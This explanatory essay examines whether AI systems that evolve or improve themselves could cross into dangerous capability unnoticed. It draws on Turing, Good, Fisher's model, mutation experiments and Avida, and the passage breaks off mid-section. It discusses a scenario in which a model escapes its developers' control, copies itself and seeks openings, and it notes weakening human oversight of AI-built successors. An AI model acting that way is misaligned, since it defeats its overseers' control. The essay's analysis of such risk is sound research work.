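# AI systems that evolve or improve themselves, and the risk of an unforeseen step into dangerous capability

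## The argument, its parts and its history

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves the means of improving later AIs, round after round. Mathematicians wrote about the idea in the 1950s. It became a practical concern when AI companies began using language models, programs that produce text and computer code, to write much of the software for the next models.

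One worry about this practice borrows from biology. Living things change by chance mutation. Most mutations are useless or harmful, and once in a long while one of them opens up a new way of living. If AI systems also keep changing, and their makers understand them only in part, a rare change might carry one of them into dangerous ability before anyone had planned for it or noticed it. Some biologists now warn of AI that evolves in this sense. The worry is a chain of claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

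1. AI systems help to build AI systems. Observation inside the companies bears on this.
2. The makers understand the resulting system only in part. Researchers test this by trying to explain what a finished system does, and then checking whether their explanations predict its behaviour.
3. Most random changes to such a system harm it or do nothing. Biologists and computer scientists can count: make many changes, record the effect of each.
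4. A few random changes help it greatly. The same counts apply, but rare events need very large samples, so theory has to carry more of the weight. Measurements of trained models show whether abilities do in fact arrive suddenly.
5. Some point exists past which the system is dangerous. Mathematical models of self-improvement bear on part of this. The rest is a decision that people make about what to count as dangerous.
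6. So the system may cross that point before anyone knows. This conclusion rests on the five premises and also on how good the tests are.

The conclusion that the system *may* cross the point unseen is hard to refute but uninformative without an estimate of how likely the crossing is. The link between the premises is also weak. Premises 1 and 2 describe engineering, where a person or a program usually proposes a change for a reason, while premises 3 and 4 describe chance. Evidence about random mutation applies to AI development only to the extent that the two processes are alike, and they are mostly different.

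The public evidence on premise 1 shows the direction of change fairly clearly but gives little information about its size. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, note that several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code. They know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting that would let an outsider work out how much faster the research now goes.

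Premise 2 concerns opacity, the gap between what a system does and what its makers can explain or predict about it. Part of the gap comes from the neural network, whose inner workings nobody wrote, and part comes from ordinary code that engineers could read if they had the time. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check the work of AI agents quickly enough. This is one professor's judgement, but if he is right, a better science of neural networks would not close the second part of the gap.

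### How developers make and change an AI system

Today's language models are neural networks, which are long calculations. The network takes in text as a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers in many layers, using a second set of numbers called weights. The result is a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. Large models have billions of weights. These determine what the model does, and engineers don't set them by hand.

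Training sets them. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are gibberish. A training program feeds in a stretch of real text, looks up the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next, and turns the error into a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up by a hair. The program moves each weight a small step down its slope:

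new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. The full list of slopes is called the gradient. The program repeats the step over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training use other signals. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one of them with many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model produces answers that a computer can mark right or wrong, and training then makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely.

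Engineers therefore know how the weights came about and can examine every one, but they cannot tell from the weights why the model gives a particular answer.

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent that can carry out a task over many steps, developers put a scaffold around it, made of ordinary program code, written instructions and tools such as a web browser. The scaffold passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model sends back, returns the results and repeats this until the task is done. A self-changing agent makes lasting changes to its own scaffold, memory, tools or weights. A person can read a change to the scaffold line by line, but can't read a change to the weights that way.

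There are four ways to make a changed system from an old one. In random mutation, the developer copies the system, makes random changes to the copy, such as adding noise to some weights or deleting a line of code, and tests the result. Recombination joins parts of two systems, for instance by splicing two programs or averaging the weights of two networks that share an ancestor. The splice point may be random, but both parent systems have already done well in testing. The third way is gradient training, described above. The fourth is to have a language model read existing code and propose an edit. Mutation, recombination and proposed edits all need selection, which means keeping or discarding variants according to a score, called fitness. Gradient training has the score built into each step.

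Mutation is the only one of these methods that makes changes without favouring those likely to help, which is very inefficient in a large network. In a network with n weights, a small random step typically gains or loses about 1/√n of what a step of the same length along the gradient would gain, and about half of such steps make the network worse. For a billion weights, 1/√n is roughly one part in thirty thousand. The other methods all favour changes that are likely to help, although they also involve chance, since the starting weights are random and a language model may propose different edits when given the same request twice. They are therefore forms of guided change, which most current development relies on.

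*Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, gives two examples of proposed edits. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, suggested a new way to spread work across Google's data centres that saved 0.7% of the company's computing power. It also found better methods of matrix multiplication, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1%. The second example is smaller. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had spent months getting the training time of a small chatbot down to just over two hours, then handed the job to an agent called Autoresearch. Within two days the agent had cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes, and five days later it was down to one hour and 39. Among other changes, the agent chose better starting values and widened the stretch of text that the model attends to. Karpathy thought none of the changes particularly novel,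 but he had missed them.

These modest gains add up, whereas premises 3 and 4 describe a long run of failures followed by one dramatic success. Guided change also supports the argument in one way and weakens it in another. Improvements come more often than under blind mutation, so a system should reach any given level of ability sooner. But whoever aims at an improvement has some reason to expect it, so surprise is less likely. The remaining surprises are mostly side effects, because gradient training favors any change that lowers the loss, and nobody has a full list of the abilities that come with a lower loss.

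### Three meanings of "threshold"

"Some point" in premise 5 can mean several things, and much of the confusion about the argument comes from running them together.

A jump is a sudden rise in a measured ability after a small change in size, training or design. Suppose a model solves one in twenty long multiplication problems, and a slightly larger model solves nineteen in twenty.

AI development passes the self-sustaining point when each round of AI-made improvement makes the next round faster without added human effort. For example, a company with a constant staff might need twelve months for one generation of AI, nine for the next and under seven for the one after, only because of the AI's help. The rounds would lengthen again if easy discoveries ran out faster than the AI's help saved time. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, have built simple models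 of this process with seven other economists. According to METR (2026), they want to forecast how capable AI systems will become, and in particular whether to expect an acceleration.

A danger threshold is a level of capability that a developer or government has named in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes one, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach that level and released it with stronger protections.

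A sudden jump in ability, a danger threshold and the point where self-improvement sustains itself are three different things. An ability that rises smoothly will still cross a danger threshold on some particular day, while a jump in long multiplication endangers nobody. A self-sustaining process could begin well below any danger threshold and run slowly for years. The terms are easy to confuse because some danger thresholds are themselves about self-improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released outside the company to meet its "High" threshold for "AI Self-Improvement". The finding is in the model's safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Meeting that threshold does not by itself mean that OpenAI has passed the self-sustaining point. A few months earlier, according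 to Hindustan Times, no AI model could yet build its own successor, though large models could build smaller ones unaided.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) already contains many parts of the argument. The paper asked whether a computer could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Turing was not writing a warning, but early on he allows for engineers who build a working machine whose operation they cannot satisfactorily describe, because their method was "largely experimental".

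Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he estimated, about sixty people might finish the programming in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He proposed a quicter way, which was to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. He did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

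A few lines later he also supplied the main objection to the evolutionary argument. He hoped that the process would go faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations". An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. This need to trace the cause links premise 2 to premise 3, because the less the makers understand, the closer their changes come to guesses. Gradient training avoids the need, since the gradient gives a direction for improvement whether or not anyone understands the network.

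Turing wanted a learning machine to include some randomness, and he explained why with the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (81). One can try the numbers in order from 51 or guess at random. Guessing may mean trying the same number twice, while working in order may mean going through a huge stretch with no solutions. Turing thought that a learning machine probably had a great many satisfactory ways to behave, so he preferred to search for one at random.

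Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also remarked that most of the programs one could put into a computer would do something senseless or apparently random, which is close to premise 3. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. The program was less opaque to Turing than a learning machine is to its teacher, because he could read the code.

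Turing also compared a mind receiving an idea to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, receiving a neutron. In a pile below critical size, the disturbance the neutron causes dies away. In a large enough pile, it grows until it destroys the pile. If each neutron releases 0.9 others on average, one neutron leads to ten in all and the process stops, whereas at 1.1 it can grow without limit. Turing thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, but that a smallish proportion respond with whole theories, and he asked whether a machine could do that too. His comparison is about ideas producing more ideas within one mind, not machines building machines. He didn't claim that the passage was a convincing argument.

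A year later, in 1951, Turing warned that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, extended the argument to machines that design machines. His 1959 report, quoted in a collection by Stafforini, already describes a good enough machine designing a better one, followed by an "explosion". Good thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In a short piece, Good (1962) set out a route that starts with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, the builders could have a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how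 it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. By definition, the machine could design better machines, but an explosion also requires each improvement to be large enough, and to take few enough resources, to bring about the next, which Good does not argue for in that passage.

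Good adds that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough" to explain to them how they can control it. This condition is easy to leave out when quoting him. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), for example, quotes Good's passage alongside those of later writers but stops just before the condition.

Good uses all three senses of threshold in these two pages, without labelling them. He conjectured a jump, thinking it fairly probable that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible, doubling the cost could make it ultraintelligent. The explosion is a self-sustaining process. His proviso about docility concerns danger, although he names no level at which anyone should act.

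Good also expected the machines to be hard to understand, and later ones to be harder. The first would probably contain a vast artificial neural network whose behaviour his theory of the brain would make "partly explicable". Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. Chance plays almost no part in the explosion itself. His conclusions do use the word "mutation", in a rule for how the network learns. A connection has a small probability of weakening by one step if it goes unused for some time, and of strengthening by one step if it contributes to a success. This change is guided, because chance affects only when a connection changes, while its use determines the direction. Good wanted the probabilities to be small because the connections would otherwise vary too quickly for the machine to be useful.

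Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Cunningham traces the later history of the idea through Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and called its arrival "the Singularity". In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. A system that improves itself by understanding how it works is nearly the opposite of one that changes through blind mutation.

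People now use "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), complains that the debate has become unfocused. The writer argues that researchers have long used AI to improve AI, and that policy driven by fear of a runaway process could end up treating this practice as the danger. The writer also thinks it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Salvaggio doubts the runaway process for a different reason. A computer can check code, and he sees no reason to infer from models' skill at tasks of that sort that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially.

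## Theory of random change: how rare successes add up

Random changes usually harm a working system because its parts already fit together, and far more rearrangements spoil the fit than improve it. In 1930 the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope. Large random turns of every knob on a nearly focused microscope will almost certainly make the image worse, but tiny turns have a close to one-half chance of making it slightly sharper. The more knobs the microscope has, the smaller the turns must be to keep that chance.

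### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher gave the comparison a mathematical form. An organism has n traits, such as body size and beak length, and each trait has a best value. With two traits, the organism is a point on a map, and the best combination of values, called the optimum, is another point at distance d. The nearer the organism is to the optimum, the higher its fitness. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism nearer to the optimum.

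If θ is the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum, then

(new distance)² = d² − 2rd cos θ + r²

This is less than d² only when cos θ is greater than r/2d, so even a step in roughly the right direction does harm if it is long enough to overshoot. With many traits the condition is hard to meet, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the line that leads to the optimum. The values of cos θ then follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The same factor makes random steps in a large neural network so inefficient. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, restate the result that Fisher derived for large n:

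probability that a mutation helps ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A mutation a fifth as long as the distance to the optimum (r/d = 0.2) helps about 38% of the time if the organism has 10 traits, 16% if it has 100, and less than 0.1% if it has 1,000. In the organism with 1,000 traits, mutations would have to be about a third as long to help 16% of the time.

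Fisher concluded that evolution must work through very small steps, but later geneticists corrected him, as Orr (1999) describes in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*. Motoo Kimura pointed out that a mutation with a tiny benefit often disappears by chance before it can spread, so mutations of intermediate size matter more. Orr then simulated adaptation all the way to the optimum, with 25 traits, and found a few large steps and many small ones. Microbes in the laboratory also often begin to adapt through single mutations with large benefits, some of which improve several traits at once, according to *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*.

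It is unclear how far this carries over to AI, because the n in the formula counts traits under selection, not genes or weights, and nobody knows what its value should be for a language model. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) report in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* that under Fisher's model adaptation slows at least in proportion to the number of traits, but slows less if each mutation affects only some of them. Well-organised program code is modular in this way, since an edit to one function may leave the others unchanged, but a trained network may not be.

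A more serious limit is that Fisher's model has one fixed optimum, and no mutation can gain more than the distance to it. The model describes how something gets better at what it already does. The dramatic form of Premise 4 is about a change that makes a new way of living possible, which the model cannot represent.

### What biologists have measured

The distribution of fitness effects describes how often new mutations help or harm an organism, and by how much. Researchers can measure it directly by making mutants and comparing each with the original. In vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, nearly 40% of random single-letter changes killed the virus and about 4% helped it. Similar experiments found that 6% of mutations were helpful in yeast and none were in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Such comparisons can reliably detect only fitness effects of about 1% or more, and finding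 no helpful mutations in a modest sample does not show that none exist.

*Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* covers the possible changes to one protein more fully. Of 1,957 single-letter mutations that alter the protein, about 1,310, or 67%, were harmful. Researchers can now measure hundreds of thousands of gene variants in parallel, and the results look milder than those from the early virus work. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) summarises the field's finding that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and only a small fraction help. Premise 3 therefore holds up well for living things, although the split between mutations that do harm and those that do nothing varies a good deal.

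The effects of mutations also vary between species. Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, used genetic variation in wild populations to estimate the effects of protein-altering mutations in eleven species and subspecies. They counted a mutation as strongly harmful if it reduces fitness by at least 1%. The share of such mutations was at most 5.4% in the birds and insects. In the other species, it ranged from 22% in vaquitas, a small porpoise, to 47% in arctic wolves. This fits Fisher's prediction that mutations do more damage in more complex organisms, although complexity is hard to measure and the links with body mass and genome size had only some support. The main analysis assumes that no mutation is helpful, so it can't be used to estimate how rare helpful ones are.

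The chance of a helpful mutation also depends on how well the system already works. Researchers bred a virus called φX174 in populations that they repeatedly cut down to three individuals, which let harmful mutations pile up. About 15% of the mutations in these lines were helpful, compared with almost none in lines with larger populations. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes a similar pattern in bacteria with defects in the machinery that builds proteins. Descendants of three badly impaired founders gained 27 mutations in that machinery between them, while descendants of three fitter founders gained none. By analogy, a random change should be more likely to help a rough prototype than a system that engineers have tuned for years. But a system tuned for one task may be far from optimal for another, and a change of environment can turn a harmful mutation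 into a helpful one.

Mutations with very large benefits are too rare to count directly, so estimates of their frequency depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Li and colleagues report that an exponential curve often fits, and under that curve the estimated frequency is very sensitive to the average benefit. Suppose that one mutation in a million has a benefit above some level. If the average benefit were 20% higher, one in a hundred thousand would. A modest error in the measured average therefore produces a tenfold error in the estimated frequency of the rare event that premise 4 depends on.

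### The claim that it only has to happen once

An event that is very unlikely in any one attempt becomes likely after enough attempts. Turtel applies this to AI in *Darwin's LLMs*. Developers around the world run millions of experiments, each producing a slightly different model, and a one-in-a-million mutation "only needs to escape once". By escape, Turtel means that a model gets out of its developers' control and causes copies of itself to be made.

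If each trial succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all of N independent trials fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after a hundred thousand trials, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. Turtel is right that rarity alone gives little protection against a large number of attempts. But this calculation depends on several assumptions, each of which can change the answer by orders of magnitude.

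This calculation assumes that such a change exists. The figure of one in a million is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. If p is one in a billion, a million trials give a probability of only 0.1%, and if no change of the permitted kind can produce the ability, no number of trials will. If there is a one in ten chance that a one-in-a-million change exists, the risk is about 6% after a million trials and never exceeds 10%, however many trials follow. But a million trials without a success show, at 95% confidence, only that p is below about three in a million, so a further ten million trials could still be very likely to produce one.

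The trials must also be independent. A million copies of one model count as a single trial of mutation, and a million fine-tuned variants may have much the same starting weights and training data. If those variants fall into a thousand groups whose members are effectively identical, the chance of any success drops from 63% to about 0.1%. The expected number of dangerous variants is still one, because a success would appear in all thousand members of a group at once.

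Something must also preserve the result. In the simplest models of a large population, a mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading, and otherwise dies out by luck. Developers likewise delete most of the variants they make, and may delete a remarkable one if their tests don't measure what makes it remarkable. This objection is weaker against Turtel's own example, since a model that has escaped and copies itself doesn't need a developer to keep it.

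Finally, the sum assumes that one change is enough.

### Valleys, neutral changes and stepping stones

Suppose instead that a dangerous ability needs two changes, A and B, each with a probability of one in a million per trial. The chance that both occur in the same trial is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². If they can occur one after the other, the chance of getting both depends on what happens to a variant that has only A.

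| Effect of A without B | What happens to variants with A | Average number of trials until one has both |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Selection keeps them | 2 million |
| None | They last for another 1,000 trials, then die out by chance | about 1 billion |
| Harms | Selection discards them at once | about 1 trillion |

If A helps, the average wait is a million trials for A and another million for B. If A is neutral and its descendants last for a thousand trials, B has about one chance in a thousand of appearing before they die out. A must then appear about a thousand times, which takes a billion trials. The figure of a thousand is arbitrary, but the example shows that neutral changes matter because they let a population keep a half-finished combination for a while, even though they bring no benefit by themselves.

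Biologists picture fitness as height in a landscape. When two mutations are each harmful alone but helpful together, a fitness valley lies between the original and the improved version. Selection favours uphill steps, so it tends to keep a population on its side of the valley. Hwang and colleagues show that valleys arise even in Fisher's simple model, which has a single optimum. Two large mutations may each bring the organism closer to the optimum but together carry it past. The number of separate peaks grows exponentially with the number of mutations available to combine.

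Real fitness landscapes have many valleys. Nichol and colleagues describe an experiment on five mutations that together make *E. coli* highly resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but selection could follow only 18 of them. In another set of 15 landscapes, each measured under drug treatment, 14 had more than one peak.

The same numbers can also be read as a sign that evolution is more capable, and we are less safe, than they first suggest. Most orders of mutations failed, but evolution needs only one that works. The measured landscapes are also tiny. To test every combination of L mutations, researchers must build 2^L strains, and by 2014 nobody had gone beyond eight mutations. Evolution may be able to get around a valley on such a map through mutations that nobody measured. Li and colleagues report that later experiments have found rugged landscapes in which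 many high points can still be reached.

Being able to mutate without harm does not guarantee a useful new trait. Biologists long thought that an accidental second copy of a gene would help evolution, because one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Li and colleagues describe a test in which *E. coli* carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, and researchers selected for a new colour. The bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently reach the new colour faster. The spare copy often broke before it became useful.

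A stepping stone is an intermediate version that selection keeps because it is already useful, and that happens to be only a few changes away from something else. It reduces the number of trials needed in the table's example from a trillion to two million. The best-known successes of both the citrate-eating bacteria and the digital organisms in the Avida program depended on earlier changes of various kinds.

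### Could a general ability arise this way?

An obvious objection to the idea that a random mutation could make an AI system dangerous is that a general ability, such as planning or scientific reasoning, probably needs many coordinated changes. If it needs ten, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the probability that all ten occur together is 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too small for any conceivable number of experiments to overcome.

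The ten changes need not arrive together. If each change helps when it comes, and selection keeps it, the average wait is ten million trials. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* addresses a similar question by examining Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky's view that one mutation gave people Merge, the mental operation that joins words into larger units. The paper discusses Orr's result that, in an already well-adapted organism, the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution.

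Under that distribution, if one helpful mutation in a million is as large as a given leap, one in a thousand is at least half as large. Two half-sized steps then take about 2,000 helpful mutations on average, while the single leap takes a million. This assumes that the two benefits add up. Li and colleagues note that benefits tend to shrink as a system gets fitter, so the advantage of smaller steps is probably less than these figures suggest. Still, a general ability that arises by chance most likely does so in several moderate steps.

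I find this the right reply to the objection, but it costs the original argument some of its force. 

Each stepping stone is a working variant that scored well enough for selection to keep it, so developers have a chance to notice the ability while it is still partial. They are more likely to be surprised when the early changes are neutral, because those changes don't affect the score and the last one can then appear to produce the whole ability at once.

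### What guided change does to the odds

All these figures are for blind mutation, but most AI development uses guided change, which raises p. If guidance makes each useful change ten times as likely, the average wait for a single change falls from a million trials to a hundred thousand. For two changes that must occur together, the wait falls a hundredfold.

The closest biological measurement that Li and colleagues describe comes from *E. coli* strains whose DNA-copying machinery researchers had altered to make some kinds of mutation more common. Strains biased towards normally rare kinds of mutation had a wider range of helpful mutations. Strains with an exaggerated form of the usual bias soon used up the improvements within reach, and had up to ten times fewer helpful mutations. The bacteria had no foresight, so this is only a loose analogy for an engineer or a language model, but it suggests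 that guidance works best when it leads to changes that have rarely been tried.

Guided development can also combine changes that would each be harmful alone. A programmer who changes the format of a file will change the code that reads it in the same edit, because either change alone would break the program. Random mutation might need a trillion trials to find such a pair, while a programmer, or a language model that writes code, routinely makes both changes together. The objection that coordinated changes are too unlikely is therefore much weaker against guided development than against random mutation.

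In exchange, the change becomes less random, and the remaining surprises are mostly side effects. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) shows that in complex organisms a helpful mutation also causes small changes in many other traits. In the earlier example with 1,000 traits, a typical helpful mutation moves toward the optimum by only about 11% of its length, and nearly all the rest of its movement is sideways. A well-aimed change should have less of this sideways movement, but developers aim only at what they measure, so traits they don't measure can still change.

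Turtel contrasts chance and guidance differently. A virus had to find its way out of the cell through random mutation, whereas an AI model can look for openings and may know how to use them. The model then guides the search itself, but this gives its developers no foresight. The risk therefore depends on what the model can do and what it tends to do when it finds an opening, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer describes it.

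## Experiments on random change in bacteria, programs and neural networks

Researchers have recorded the effects of random changes in bacteria over decades and in small computer programs over thousands of generations. More recently, they have added random numbers to the weights of language models.

### Citrate use in *E. coli*

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of identical *E. coli* bacteria, which live on a little glucose. Every day his laboratory moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six or seven generations before the next move. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, so it can revive the bacteria and restart evolution from that point.

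The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* cannot eat when oxygen is present. The bacteria have a gene, citT, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but they use it only without oxygen. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that a variant that could grow weakly on citrate appeared in one of the twelve populations just before generation 31,500. A copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and put citT next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Shortly after generation 33,000, stronger variants took over and the population grew several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability thirty years into the experiment.

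The mutation might be extremely rare, or earlier mutations might have prepared the way for it. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tried to tell which by reviving frozen bacteria and replaying their evolution. If the mutation were merely rare, bacteria from every period should have had the same small chance of producing it, but later bacteria produced citrate-eaters significantly more often, though still very rarely. Blount and colleagues found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. The result for the ancestor puts its chance of the mutation below about one in 2.8 trillion per cell, at 95% confidence.

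Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that citrate use took so long to evolve in Lenski's experiment because of the conditions in the flasks. They gave bacteria either citrate alone or citrate with just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, the first within 12 generations and strong ones within 100. Six of the 46 came from the strain that Lenski had used, each after 63 days. Bacteria without the citT gene never evolved the ability to eat citrate.

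Their explanation starts with extra copies of citT, a common kind of mutation, which let a little citrate into the cell. When cells have almost nothing else to eat, they can live on that small amount, which gives their descendants time to acquire the better switch. In Lenski's flasks, the extra copies help only briefly, once the glucose has run out. The rest of the time they are a burden, and the daily dilution tends to remove the cells that carry them. Cells also expel another nutrient, succinate, in exchange for citrate, and Lenski's strain needs a further mutation to take the succinate back in. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a later comment in the dispute, stresses that the common laboratory strain K-12 doesn't need that second mutation.

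Lenski's group still holds that the trait depended on the population's history. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* summarises the group's account, in which the bacteria had adapted early on to feeding on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. This appears to have altered their metabolism so that access to citrate, which had been harmful, became slightly helpful. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* complicates the argument for both sides. Strains that researchers rebuilt with only two mutations, one for citrate and one for succinate, can use citrate fully, yet in Lenski's flasks the trait apparently could not evolve through those two mutations without earlier changes.

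In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, a news report for The Scientist, Taylor calls the dispute more a matter of semantics than of science, and this view has some merit. Van Hofwegen and colleagues show that the ancestral strain didn't need 31,000 generations of preparation once taking up even a little citrate was beneficial. They do not show why later bacteria did better than earlier ones in the replays, which rarity alone can't explain. The two results are compatible if the first mutation leads to further gains under one experiment's conditions but not under the other's. The time an ability takes to evolve then depends heavily on what the environment rewards. Changing the reward cut that time from tens of thousands of generations to a hundred or fewer, although the mutations were as random as before.

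Van Hofwegen and colleagues also stress that no gene acquired a new function, and they call the event unremarkable for that reason. The bacteria already had the citrate transporter and merely began to use it in the presence of oxygen. Yet the population grew several-fold, because nothing else in the flask was eating the citrate.

### Digital organisms in Avida

Bacteria have thousands of genes, and some of the mutations that prepared the way for citrate use are still unknown. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied a similar question using Avida, where they could record every mutation. Avida is software in which small programs copy themselves, with errors, and compete for running time. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, initially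 at an average of 0.225 per copy.

A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The speedup rose with difficulty, from a factor of 2 for the easiest operations to 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction and had to apply it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest version of EQU that the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

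| Operations that earned a bonus | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million in the first row. The extra attempts did not make up for the lack of rewarded intermediate steps. But no particular step was essential, because whichever one or two simpler operations the researchers left unrewarded, at least one population in ten still found EQU by another path.

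In 19 of the 23 successful populations in the first row, the first program with EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. In the other four, it differed by two. Nearly everything EQU required had evolved before this step, although the step itself looks like the dramatic single change of premise 4. In the population studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Of these, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, 26 of them before the last mutation. Across the 23 populations, the parent programs could already perform between four and eight of the eight simpler operations, with a median of seven. Tests for these operations would have revealed most of the preparation for EQU, which would have emerged without warning if it were the only operation tested.

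Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they occurred. The closely studied line took 111 mutational steps to reach EQU, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these came immediately before EQU and destroyed the ability to perform a simpler operation. Only two programs carried that damaged version. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, it lost that ability, so EQU depended on the mutation. They found the same dependence in three of the 23 populations. A population can therefore cross a fitness valley if the next mutation arrives before the damaged variant dies out, and with 3,600 programs this happened often enough for the researchers to observe it.

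These counts come from the ancestors of winners, so they don't show how likely a new mutation is to help or harm. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral, and only a small fraction help, much as in living things.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they biased the experiment by choosing a complex operation whose parts were also useful. They answer that evolutionary theory requires this condition, which is a fair answer about evolution. For AI, it matters whether training rewards the parts of a dangerous ability, and in some cases it plainly does. For example, developers train models to find errors in code and to operate a computer over many steps, and an attack on a computer network needs both skills.

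### Random edits to ordinary software

Avida's designers chose a programming language that tolerates mutation better than most. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) applies the biologists' measurement to ordinary software, which people usually think of as brittle because one wrong character can stop a program from running. Researchers edit the code at random, run the program's tests and count how many edited versions still pass.

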